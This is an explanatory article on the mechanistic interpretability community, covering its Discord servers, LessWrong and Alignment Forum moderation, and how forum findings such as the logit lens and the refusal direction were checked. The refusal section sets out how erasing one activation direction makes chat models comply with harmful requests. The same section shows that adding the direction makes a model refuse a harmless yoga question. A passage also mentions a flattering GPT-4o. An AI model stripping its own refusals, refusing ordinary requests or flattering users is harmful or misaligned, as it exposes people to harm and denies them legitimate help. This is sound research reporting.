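Nanda had already published a list of 200 open problems, but Levoso thought newcomers needed more. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on proposed research projects, had just received far more interest in interpretability than it could accommodate. Its most popular project, on how transformers search for solutions, was the first choice of 46 applicants. One of the camp's organisers said a shortage of proposals was a main bottleneck. Levoso believed that many interpretability projects required only basic computer science skills, and that people the camp had turned away could run them if they had somewhere to find teammates.

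The announcement led to a debate about whether the field needed another server when EleutherAI's already had more than 22,000 members. Levoso and the others involved had advertised the new server there. They thought EleutherAI's server was good for following AI safety research but had not seen small interpretability projects happen on it. It also discouraged beginner questions and requests for technical support, which they wanted to welcome. They believed small projects needed a smaller, more dedicated community.

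Levoso offered to lead the first project, on algorithm distillation. This method trains a transformer on records of another system learning a task, so that the transformer picks up the learning process as well as the finished skill. If few people joined, the server would be used only for that project. The organizers would consider the server a success if it produced some projects that would not have happened otherwise, even if its members later moved to private chat groups and it went inactive.

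The server survived, and by 2026 it had more than 3,000 members. But Levoso and a fellow organiser known as Burny concede in their Manifund funding appeal, *Mechanistic interpretability discord events and research*, that it has never been very active for its size. They say that Levoso has organised research projects and hackathons there, but not how many projects finished or what became of the participants, so it is unclear whether the server has met its founders' modest test.

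### A paper a week

The server's most regular activity has been a reading group. By 27 September 2023 it had been running for 22 weeks, which puts its start in late April. According to *Mechanistic interpretability reading group*, an open invitation from that September, the organisers shortlisted four or five papers each week and members voted on which to read next. The group met online for about an hour on Wednesdays. Sometimes a paper's author came to answer questions. On 27 September it was Juhan Bae, a co-author of a study that traces a language model's outputs back to the training examples that influenced them.

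The group had also begun to record some sessions and transcribe them with Whisper. This let people in unsuitable time zones follow the sessions, and outsiders could consult the records, unlike most of the discussion in Slack.

Alice Rigg, a researcher from Ottawa, later led the meetings. *Applications w/ Alice Rigg*, a podcast episode about applying to research programmes, introduces her as one of the server's moderators. By autumn 2024, Rigg was choosing papers with a rating scale from 1 (promising) to 3 (outstanding). Eight papers were in the queue that season, and four had authors who had agreed to attend. Rigg knew a fifth paper's authors but was not sure they would come. The change probably produced a better reading list than a vote, but it made the group depend more on Rigg's time and contacts.

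The group's own page, Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group, claims that many members formed "fruitful partnerships" through it, but the page is promotional and gives no examples. It is easier to believe that a beginner could put questions directly to the researcher who had done an experiment, without paying for a conference or knowing anyone in the field.

### Which still operate, and what they cost

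All of these were still running in 2026. Neuronpedia still directs people with quick questions to the Slack, and TransformerLens has a current invitation to it. The organisers of Levoso's Discord still run its reading group in their spare time, and in June the server hosted the fourth Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon.

Slack invitation links need to be kept up to date. The link in Bloom's old comment differs from the one that TransformerLens now gives, and a reader who follows the old one may be unable to join. Staff at Pipedream, a software company, reported that every invitation to their Slack expired after 30 days and admitted at most 400 people. They renewed the link by hand and sometimes missed the deadline. An expired link is a minor nuisance for an employee with a company account, but a student who finds it in a two-year-old forum post has no other way to join.

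Lost history can be a bigger problem. Electro-Smith, an audio electronics company, moved its community to Discord because its Slack kept messages for only 90 days, so nobody could search older discussions. The maintainers of the interpretability workspace have not said publicly whether it has the same limit. If it does, an explanation a maintainer wrote in January is gone by May, and someone has to write it again for the next person who asks. Newcomers can search old conversations on EleutherAI's Discord.

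Discord avoids these problems but still lacks people willing to lead projects. Levoso's server is much smaller than EleutherAI's, as its founders wanted, yet most of its members only read. EleutherAI's server is proportionally no more active. Its 200-odd active members a month would be about 1% of the 22,000 it had in 2023, so size explains little of the inactivity on Levoso's server. A project needs someone who will choose a question, divide up the work and keep answering messages for weeks, and few volunteers have that much time.

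Levoso and Burny have appealed for money to cover that time. They asked for $100,000 to $180,000 to work full-time for a year, or $18,000 to $40,000 to work part-time, and said that even $500 would help pay for computing. Their highest figure is less than a fifth of what Apart sought on the same site in 2025. The pair planned to lead projects, run more hackathons, start a newsletter and make explanatory videos. They said the plan could fail if people did not want to use the server whatever the organisers did, or if the server became busy without producing good research.

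A university course can secure the same attention. In spring 2026, Northeastern University put students into teams to study how language models represent concepts from fields outside computer science. Each team was to include a doctoral student from the field being studied, one or more computer science or machine learning students and a mentor from Northeastern's Bau Lab, and to aim for a paper at a leading conference. The course had a channel on the Discord server of NDIF, the research service associated with NNsight. Its teams had a mentor and a timetable from the first week, while Levoso's volunteers had to arrange these themselves. The course expected students to already know linear algebra, probability, deep learning and Python.

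## How posting works on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are built around posts, unlike the Slack and Discord servers. The two sites share code, a database and user accounts, and everything that appears on the Forum also appears on LessWrong.

### From draft to front page

Anyone can open a LessWrong account with a username, an email address and a password. Writers draft posts in the site's editor and can share drafts by link to get comments before publishing. A moderator reads each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. The site's instructions compare a first post to a university application. Under these instructions, the opening paragraphs should make the main point obvious, and the post should answer well-known counterarguments. Moderators hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard, according to the instructions.

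Once moderators have approved a user, that user's later posts normally go live immediately, and moderators then sort them into Frontpage posts and Personal blogposts. According to LessWrong's FAQ, Frontpage posts must be broadly relevant to the site's interests, must not depend on recent events, and should try to explain rather than persuade, so a report on an experiment fits better than a hackathon announcement. Most homepage readers never see Personal blogposts because they have to tick a box to display them.

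### How votes decide what readers see

LessWrong calls its vote scores karma. A user's own karma is the total for everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. A normal vote takes one click, while a strong vote requires holding the button down. jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, lists the values:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
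| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Scores are hard to compare because votes carry different weights. The 143 points on Miller and Neo's post about the "an" neuron could have come from 143 newcomers or from about 16 strong votes by users with 10,000 karma. Hovering over the score shows the number of votes.

LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of. A high score therefore shows that experienced users liked a post, even if nobody has repeated its experiments. By July 2022 the site had added a separate agreement vote for comments, so readers can upvote a well-argued objection they disagree with.

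The homepage's list of latest posts balances karma against age. LessWrong's FAQ says it uses the same formula as Hacker News, a site for sharing technology links. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gives a slightly simplified version:

rank = (p − 1)^0.8 / (t + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Here p is the number of points and t is the post's age in hours. The penalties push down certain kinds of items on Hacker News and don't matter for this example. Suppose one post has 101 points and is 22 hours old, while another has 11 points and is four hours old:

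Older post: 100^0.8 / 24^1.8 ≈ 39.8 / 305 ≈ 0.13

Newer post: 10^0.8 / 6^1.8 ≈ 6.3 / 25.2 ≈ 0.25

The newer post ranks higher despite having about a tenth of the points. If nobody votes again, the older post overtakes it about four hours later, because the difference in age matters less as both get older. But age has a larger exponent than points, so ten times the points keeps a post above a given rank only about 10^(0.8/1.8) ≈ 2.8 times as long.

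Early votes strongly affect a post's ranking. If a new post has two points, one strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma multiplies its ranking score by 6.3. The formula describes Hacker News in 2009, so LessWrong's current numbers may differ, but any similar formula gives a few experienced users a lot of influence over whether people see a post.

Readers can adjust the list with tags, which label posts by topic. In 2022, each reader could add or subtract a fixed number of points for a tag. If a reader gave interpretability 20 extra points, a 21-point post on the subject would appear where a 41-point post normally would. In 2025 the site also introduced a feed that picks old and new posts to suit each reader. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both sites, said the feed still showed too many old posts. In November 2025, 748 posts competed for readers' attention, or about 25 a day.

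### Comments, curation and the yearly review

Comments are the sites' closest equivalent to referee reports, but authors can moderate them. Authors with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their Personal blogposts and ban users from commenting there. Doing the same on Frontpage posts requires more than 2,000 karma. An established author can therefore keep a critic out of the comments, though the critic can still write a separate post.

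Each week, moderators also choose about three Frontpage posts as Curated and email them to subscribers. There were more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half open the email. For a researcher without a university or company to publicise the work, being curated can matter more than a few dozen extra points.

In the annual LessWrong Review, users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote on which were most valuable. The delay lets reviewers consider whether anyone built on a result or refuted it. But reviewing is voluntary, so an error in an obscure post can easily go uncorrected. *Review AI Alignment posts*, a moderator's appeal for reviewers, reports that many people in the field wanted more of a review process. The moderator had hesitated to set up an official one because the field was too young to have agreed standards of quality.

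### Who may post on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is more selective than LessWrong. Only its small group of full members can post and comment there without review or promote work from LessWrong. When a piece is promoted, its author can join the discussion of it on the Forum. The Forum keeps its own karma score, which LessWrong displays next to an omega symbol. The Forum launched in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. By its third anniversary, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

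Non-members have had a more direct route since August 2021. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) explains that they can submit to the Forum and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the submission is rejected. Meanwhile, the submission is public on LessWrong, so people can comment immediately and moderators can consider those comments when deciding.

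The Alignment Forum's FAQ says that working professionally on alignment is not enough to become a member, and that several existing members should be excited about a candidate's work. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a moderator described three usual routes: writing LessWrong comments that members promote, being known for good alignment research, or attending an event whose participants the moderators want to admit. The moderator had recently reviewed old applications before one such event and approved three or four people.

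In 2021 a researcher complained about this system in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The researcher had just published summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning with Owen Shen, and had then failed to become a member after "a long and opaque process". The researcher got no reply to the application form, and the moderators had not published an acceptance rate or examples of a sufficient record. The researcher said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum. The researcher also worried that membership based on trust could look like an old boys' club, and that having to post first on a site about rationality might put off other academics.

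The moderators replied that they accepted almost no applications for Alignment Forum membership, and that applicants had misunderstood what it was for. They said a member was more like a curator or journal editor than an author. They also said that anyone could comment on LessWrong and get an answer, which few journals allowed, and that researchers valued the Alignment Forum because they could expect most of what they read there to be good. The moderators rejected trial memberships because people who lost them would be angry, and estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff.

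The comparison with a journal editor answers part of the complaint, since authors rarely expect to become editors. They do expect to be able to submit a paper and learn the outcome, and in 2021 the Forum did not make this easy. The August change largely fixed that problem but did not make membership more transparent. One moderator also conceded that the moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability, which they had not followed closely because its researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues.

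In 2023 a LessWrong user questioned the link between the sites, finding it odd that someone might need to read LessWrong's core essays on rationality before posting about mechanistic interpretability. A moderator replied that interpretability was one of the subjects where understanding probability, causality and the philosophy of science mattered most, wherever people had learned about them. The moderator also wished there were another forum for the field, which had grown much larger, and considered renaming or closing the Alignment Forum. Lightcone was still running it in December 2025.

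### The newcomers of 2023

AI had already begun to crowd out LessWrong's other subjects. No core topic accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021, but AI posts increased sharply from April 2022. In spring 2023, as AI became headline news, traffic was about double that of a year earlier and the quality of first submissions fell. A moderator, Ruby, described eight levels of contribution:

| Level | Contribution |
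|---|---|
| 7 | Work by the very top researchers |
| 6 | Work by aspiring researchers and seriously engaged people |
| 5 | Seems new and interesting |
| 4 | Goes beyond beginners' questions |
| 3 | Not very wrong or confused |
| 2 | Largely well written or earnest |
| 1 | Written by a human |
| 0 | Spam |

Until then moderators had approved almost anything at level 2 or above, and sometimes downvoted what they approved. Ruby now expected to require a level somewhere between 2.5 and 4. Unless moderators judge posts more accurately, raising the threshold keeps out more bad posts but also turns away more good ones. Ruby thought the right threshold depended on volume, since a site can absorb a few weak posts a day but not hundreds.

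Another moderator proposed limiting new users to one comment a day and one post a week until other users had upvoted them. The moderators adopted a gentler limit of three comments a day and one post a week, and let users comment more as their karma grew. They also began checking each user's first comment against the new standard. For a few weeks that spring, they rejected about nine comments and a few posts a day, while two or three comments a day from newer users met the standard.

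In LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, Ruby announced a section that displays rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason, and invites users to challenge the decisions. Standard reasons include basic material about AI, ignoring earlier discussion of the subject and muddled reasoning. Previously, moderators had to either approve a weak post and let many readers waste time on it, or block it where nobody could see the moderators' mistakes. Ruby argued that newcomers should also find the new system less frightening, since one moderator's note hurts less than downvotes from many strangers.

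The list lets readers inspect the moderators' judgement, whereas most journals keep their rejections confidential. But it works as a check only if experienced users read through the rejected submissions, and the growing number makes that less likely.

### Text written by language models

By 2025 much of the extra volume came from language models. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that new content had more than tripled that year and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI text. Rejections jumped in March, and Lightcone attributed the jump to an overly flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. New software cut the moderators' processing time by about 40%, but if the amount to review tripled, they would still have had about 1.8 times as much work.

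LessWrong's March 2025 rules barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for every statement and spent at least one minute per 50 words. AI agents needed a human collaborator who would vouch for the work, unless the agent had little-known information and believed, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

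In early 2026 the moderators replaced the rules for established users. Writers must now put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. If an automated detector finds too much AI text outside these blocks, the site rejects the post, even when the writer has a long record. Writers may still use a model for light editing and research help.

Neel Nanda objected to the rule on labeling AI text. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in the style of earlier posts, and then edits the result. The rule as written would have required Nanda to label several widely read posts as AI text, including a guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher, and readers might then have skipped them. Nanda suggested that authors instead declare that they stand by a text as fully as if they had written it.

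LessWrong's moderators replied that they did not trust authors to judge this, because even high-karma users often got it wrong. They want a post to be testimony, so that when an author calls a result surprising, readers can assume the author was surprised. But they also said that Nanda's posts were acceptable and that the detector had given all four a score of zero. They invited anyone in a similar position to ask for an exemption before publishing. In practice, the limit depends more on the detector and the moderators' judgement than on the wording of the rule. First-time posters have less reason to expect the benefit of the doubt than well-known researchers, who can settle a doubtful case with a message.

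### Why interpretability researchers posted there

Researchers could publish quickly on the forums, which was an obvious attraction. Miller and Neo posted their expanded hackathon project about three weeks after the January 2023 event. The autoencoder team from EleutherAI's server announced its preprint on the Alignment Forum in September 2023, months before the conference paper appeared. The Forum's founders had expected this, and the FAQ lists immediate publication among a forum's advantages over journals and conferences.

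In an Alignment Forum poll, 34 early users wanted machine-learning research of the kind done by safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind almost as much as theory, rating them 4.2 and 4.4 out of five. Open Philanthropy provided broader evidence of influence by surveying people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, with about 200 respondents in 2020 and 350 in 2023. Its 2020 estimate put the cost of LessWrong at $46 per unit of career impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Eli Rose, who worked on the grants, cautioned that the survey selected people who had benefited and captured harms poorly. The survey also covered several fields, so it does not show how many people LessWrong brought into interpretability.

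Good comments could improve the work, as when a reader gave the autoencoder team a list of academic papers it had missed. But in 2022 one reader had almost stopped reading the AI posts, complaining that there were so many, and so few cited earlier work, that it was impossible to tell at a glance which contained new ideas. Academics later complained that they never saw the posts.

Finally, people could post without an employer, a degree or a conference fee. This mattered most to those without a research record. Someone with a good paper and a university position could already publish elsewhere, as the person who complained about membership had done, but a weekend researcher with one interesting graph had few alternatives.

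### Whether to publish at all

The same openness worried some people in AI safety. Others might use findings about how networks work to build more powerful networks before anyone can make them safe. An early 2023 essay, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability but argued against doing all of it in public indefinitely. It argued that researchers whose findings could substantially advance the most capable AI systems should share them only within a network of people who had promised not to use them for that purpose, and acknowledged that this would slow research.

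In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (21 April 2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan worried that basic discoveries about networks often suggest ways to improve them. They found no general answer and concluded that researchers should weigh how much each result helps alignment against how much it helps build more capable systems. Publishing a method for detecting deception would be easier to justify than an explanation of why one network design learns faster than another.

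Commenters disagreed about how likely the harm was. One accepted that researchers should hold back a result they strongly suspect will make AI more capable, as physicists once did with work relevant to nuclear weapons, but saw no reason to treat interpretability as especially risky. Another thought that making systems more capable was easier than understanding them and attracted far more people and money, so any shared insight would probably help capabilities first. This commenter also thought that people might not understand a powerful system even if interpretability helped them understand the parts it was built from.

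They also disagreed about recruitment. One argument for publishing was that it builds a movement. A commenter reported that experienced academics often considered the aims of mechanistic interpretability too ambitious, and that published successes could change their minds. An opponent of open publication preferred to recruit through invited workshops and communities of people already concerned about alignment, which would carry less risk. But organisers can only invite people they already know about, and few would have known to invite Cunningham's future collaborators or a web developer who found EleutherAI through Reddit.

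Keeping a result secret makes the most sense when it has an obvious use in building AI and only a few people need it for safety work. There is the least reason to withhold methods such as activation patching, because many researchers must test them on many models before anyone can trust them. Researchers often cannot tell in advance which kind of result they have. An October 2023 post mocked the resulting caution in its title, "I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines".

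Researchers continued to publish a great deal of interpretability work, on the forums and elsewhere. This doesn't show how many followed the advice to withhold findings, because withheld findings were never posted.

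## Findings first published as forum posts, and how they were checked

Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can check a finding by arguing with it in the comments, repeating the experiment or running the author's code, though nobody has to. Four findings drew enough attention to show how this works: a way of reading a model's intermediate predictions, a claim about why chat models refuse requests, the solutions to two public puzzles, and a report that a popular method had failed.

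### The logit lens

Miller and Neo used the logit lens to find the "an" neuron. The technique became known through *interpreting GPT* (2020), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, who claimed that GPT-2 forms a rough guess at the next token partway through its layers and then refines it.

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and represents each position by 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, it rescales these numbers and multiplies them by an output matrix, which gives a score for each of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist applied the same final step to the middle layers. Write h for the residual stream after some layer, LN for the rescaling and W for the output matrix. The model's real scores are

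scores = LN(h + everything the later layers add) W

The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

lens(h) = LN(h) W

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, the first being the score for a comma and the second the score for "million". Ignoring the rescaling, a middle layer with h = (1, 2) gives the comma 1 point and "million" 2, so the lens shows "million". If the later layers add (3, −1), the total becomes (4, 1) and the model predicts a comma. Something like this happened when nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, while the next word in the abstract is "billion".

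The evidence was mainly plots for a few passages, with a notebook where readers could try their own. In most cases the model's final choice was already among the top candidates by the middle layers. In one of the exceptions, a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed this only in the last few layers.

nostalgebraist also made a stronger claim, that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. After a single layer, the activations looked more like the final output than like the input token. The measure was KL divergence, and a commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that it isn't a true distance, so a big jump away from one end of the network need not mean a big jump away from the other. Gurkenglas and another reader suggested measuring from the input instead. nostalgebraist did so and found a much smaller jump,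 with some rare tokens, including "plasma", surviving well into the later layers. The post now has a long addendum on this and credits both readers.

One reader's correction, that GPT-2 used separate matrices for its input and output, was wrong, and nostalgebraist answered with the line numbers in OpenAI's code where the same matrix appears twice. A later commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, published a few months before the post, had introduced essentially the same technique, and suggested that people cite both.

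The post's most serious weakness was that it examined only GPT-2. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on other models, and found that it extracted little from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Keeping the model's last layer in the calculation helped somewhat. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested more models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and found further failures. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top guess was often the input token itself in more than half the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2.

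Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens was biased. Averaged over a lot of text, it gave some tokens far more probability than the model's final layer did. For a GPT-Neo model, the bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = lens(A h + b)

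The vector b stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A accounts for layers representing the same information in different coordinates. Training adjusts A and b until the lens's predictions match the model's own final predictions as closely as possible. The team did not train on the correct next tokens, because the lens might have learned things that the model had not. For a model the size of the largest GPT-2, A would have about 2.6 million numbers per layer, compared with about 80 million for a new output matrix.

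The tuned lens had lower bias and made better predictions than the logit lens across the models tested. Because it learns its correction from data, the team checked whether it relied on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that affected the lens most. Removing these from the model's activations tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

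The idea is still in use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's July 2026 paper, presents its Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens. To build it, the researchers measured how a tiny change in a middle layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J.

| Lens | What goes into the model's final step | Source of the correction |
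|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, 2020 | h | None |
| Tuned lens, 2023 | A h + b | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens, 2026 | J h | Average effect of small changes in h |

A self-described beginner soon tested Anthropic's new Jacobian lens and posted the results on LessWrong in *J-Lens* (2026). The older logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested on the smallest GPT-2, and in 22 of 23 layers on the next size up. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, the task Anthropic designed it for.

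The beginner checked the code in two ways. Setting J to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, reproduced the logit lens exactly, and a numerical test of the derivatives agreed to within about one part in a million. The experiment still provides little evidence about Anthropic's result, for three reasons the beginner notes in the post. It used at most 150 text sequences to calculate J, while Anthropic used 1,000 prompts. The larger model had only 355 million weights, and the logit lens works unusually well on the GPT-2 family.

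### A single direction behind refusal

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) claimed that one direction in the residual stream largely determines whether a model refuses. They did the work in Neel Nanda's group at MATS and posted it on 27 April 2024 as a preview of a paper.

They had first looked for a refusal circuit. Activation patching gave them its rough outlines but little insight, so they looked for a direction instead. They ran each model on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

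r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), r would be (2, 0), so the groups would differ only in the first number. A real model has one such difference for each layer at each of several token positions. The team tried them all on a separate set of instructions and kept the most effective.

A model may not use a difference between two averages, so the team tested r by erasing it from the activations and by adding it. When they erased r, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly complied. When they added r, models refused harmless requests. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that such information could be dangerous. The team reported both effects in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights in the full paper. They did not claim to know what r represents, and said it might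 be something like "harm" or "danger".

The post drew 87 comments. In one of the first disputes, Dan H passed on a complaint from Andy Zou that Zou's 2023 paper, which had used a similar direction to alter refusals, showed "exactly this". Arditi disagreed, and other researchers listed differences, including the erasure of the direction at every layer and the number of models. The post had not cited Zou's paper, but within a day the team had added a section on related work. It also removed a note on how to cite the post.

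Arthur Conmy, who knew all the post's authors, thought both sides had assumed bad faith. He credited the critics with improving the post but rejected the accusation that it duplicated earlier work. He also noted that Dan H had added the request for a citation after Arditi replied. Voters had meanwhile lowered the complaint's score to −18, which made a partly justified criticism harder to find.

A commenter asked how readers could know, without numbers, that the change had not damaged the models in other ways. The commenter then ran a quick test on Llama 3, and the altered model predicted ordinary text slightly better than the original. The commenter warned that this might be because the original had been compressed more heavily, and another reader added that compression degrades Llama 3 unusually badly.

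The team replied that it already planned proper tests, and the preprint, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, included them. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points out of 100. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The team also reported that the method was much less effective on Meta's Llama 2 models when their default instructions to avoid harmful content were present.

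Others doubted that the result proved much about interpretability. One critic argued that further training already removes refusals, so the team's method had to work better than that before anyone should trust the underlying theory more. Rohin Shah answered that choosing a behaviour people care about, and then succeeding, was at least better evidence than finding whatever feature was easy to see. Nanda called the work a partial success and conceded that the team had not compared the two methods carefully.

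The preprint appeared on 17 June, 51 days after the post. Arditi and colleagues last revised it on 30 October. They presented versions at an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability and, after peer review, in the main programme of NeurIPS 2024.

Later researchers kept the experiment and questioned the word "single". Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole families of directions that control refusal. Each family forms a cone:

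r = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

Here the v's are perpendicular directions, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights also works. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, also cites work that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can apparently represent a request as harmful and still comply.

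Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, incomplete questions and tasks that a model can't do. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the direction for safety refusals suppressed those but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the other kinds. The 2024 team had therefore found a direction that controls refusal, but had not shown that the model represents refusal as one thing.

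The control does not work in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The best candidate direction that left the model coherent reversed only 4% of the refusals tested. Arditi's team had warned in the original post that the pattern might not hold for future models trained differently. Researchers still use the direction as a measuring tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, combines it with the tuned lens to study why models refuse less often when they must answer a multiple-choice question.

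### Stephen Casper's two challenges

Researchers had no known answer against which to check the logit lens or the refusal direction. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted two challenges on the forums that did have known answers. In each, solvers received a network trained on data labeled by a secret rule, and had to recover the rule and explain how the network worked. Casper thought that interpretability researchers had mostly chosen problems they knew they could solve, and that a rule chosen by somebody else would be a fairer test.

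Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both challenges during an Alignment Jam that spring. They submitted an early version at the end of the weekend, and Heimersheim posted the first full solution, for a small image network, on 9 May. After the hackathon, he added two kinds of causal test, as *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains. In the intervention tests, he changed values inside the network to see whether its answers changed as the proposed explanation predicted. In causal scrubbing, a researcher replaces an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If the network's performance collapses, the explanation is missing something.

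These tests matter because a solver can correctly guess a rule from the inputs and outputs alone, which would satisfy half of Casper's challenge without explaining any computation inside the network. The pair also published a notebook that reproduces all their results with about 13 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. Casper, who knew the rule, confirmed the solution.

In the transformer challenge, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network assigned its labels but did not recover Casper's rule. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover it, because the network had never learned it. Training rewards a network for correctly labelling the examples it sees, and many different computations can do that. Similarly, a student who has memorised a times table can give correct answers without knowing how to multiply.

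Casper accepted this and marked the challenge "solved*", adding the asterisk because the pair had not found the program behind the labels but had made a strong case that finding it would not be tractable. He praised their work in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He and Nanda, who had offered $500 for each solution, donated $1,500 to AI Safety Support at the winners' request.

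Whether the asterisk is fair depends on the purpose of the test. The pair succeeded if the aim is to find out what a network does, since a solver who had reported Casper's rule would have been wrong about the network. If the aim is to show that researchers can read an unknown algorithm out of a network, only the image challenge counts. Casper could also confirm the image solution by comparing it with his own rule, but he had no answer key for the transformer and had to judge the argument as a reader of any other post would.

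After the qualified verdict, at least one other person published a separate analysis of the transformer challenge. Bau Lab, a university research group, now hosts similar puzzles. Its *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small networks trained on tasks such as finding the largest number in a list, along with starter code and weights. These are good practice, but the lab announces the task, so solvers only have to explain the mechanism, while solvers of Casper's challenges also had to work out the hidden rule.

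### A negative result from Google DeepMind

Cunningham and colleagues showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features that look interpretable. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether such features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*).

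The standard tool for such a task is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. For an activation x, it calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses w and b. An ordinary probe can use every number in x. The team compared this with probes that used only a few autoencoder features.

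The team had good reason to expect a probe limited to a few features to do better than an ordinary one. If most harmful requests in the training data come wrapped in a story, an ordinary probe might partly learn to detect stories, and fail when an attacker tries something else. A probe that can use only a few features, one of which means "harmful request", is less likely to learn such accidental patterns. To test this, the team trained the probes on some kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and tested them on new kinds.

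The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, while the autoencoder probes did worse. The team concluded that linear probes take little compute and work very well. Because of this work and parallel studies, it announced that it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

One of those parallel studies started on the forum. Its researchers first posted encouraging results on probing with autoencoder features, then ran stricter tests for a paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they described the new results as "substantially more negative". The autoencoder probes did not consistently beat ordinary methods, even in difficult conditions chosen to favour them. The researchers also warned that an autoencoder that rebuilds activations more accurately may be no better at useful tasks.

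Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) published that work at ICML, after peer review, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They had also found autoencoders promising for spotting misleading patterns in data and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods then gave similar results. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind post, so the two are not fully independent. Researchers used *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to compare ways of doing a different task, finding where a model stores a particular variable. Autoencoder features did no better than the individual numbers in the model's activations, and methods trained on labelled examples did better than both.

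In a reply to DeepMind's post, another researcher concluded from the strong performance of simple methods that earlier successes with autoencoders were less impressive than they had seemed, because the tasks were easier than people had assumed. The researcher also suggested that tasks on which any interpretability method beats simple alternatives may be rarer than researchers had hoped.

It is hard to say how many people changed their plans because of the post. DeepMind's team said it had changed its own, but it made that decision before publishing the post. Other groups kept working with autoencoders. In 2026, Joad and colleagues used DeepMind's published autoencoders to show that different kinds of refusal share a core of common features. Their work fits the negative results reasonably well, because they used autoencoders to describe a model's internal structure, which a simple classifier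 could not have done, rather than to detect something a probe could find more easily.

### What each kind of check catches

The checks worked at very different speeds.

| Finding | Problem | Who found it | Time after the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fails on GPT-Neo | nostalgebraist | Under a year |
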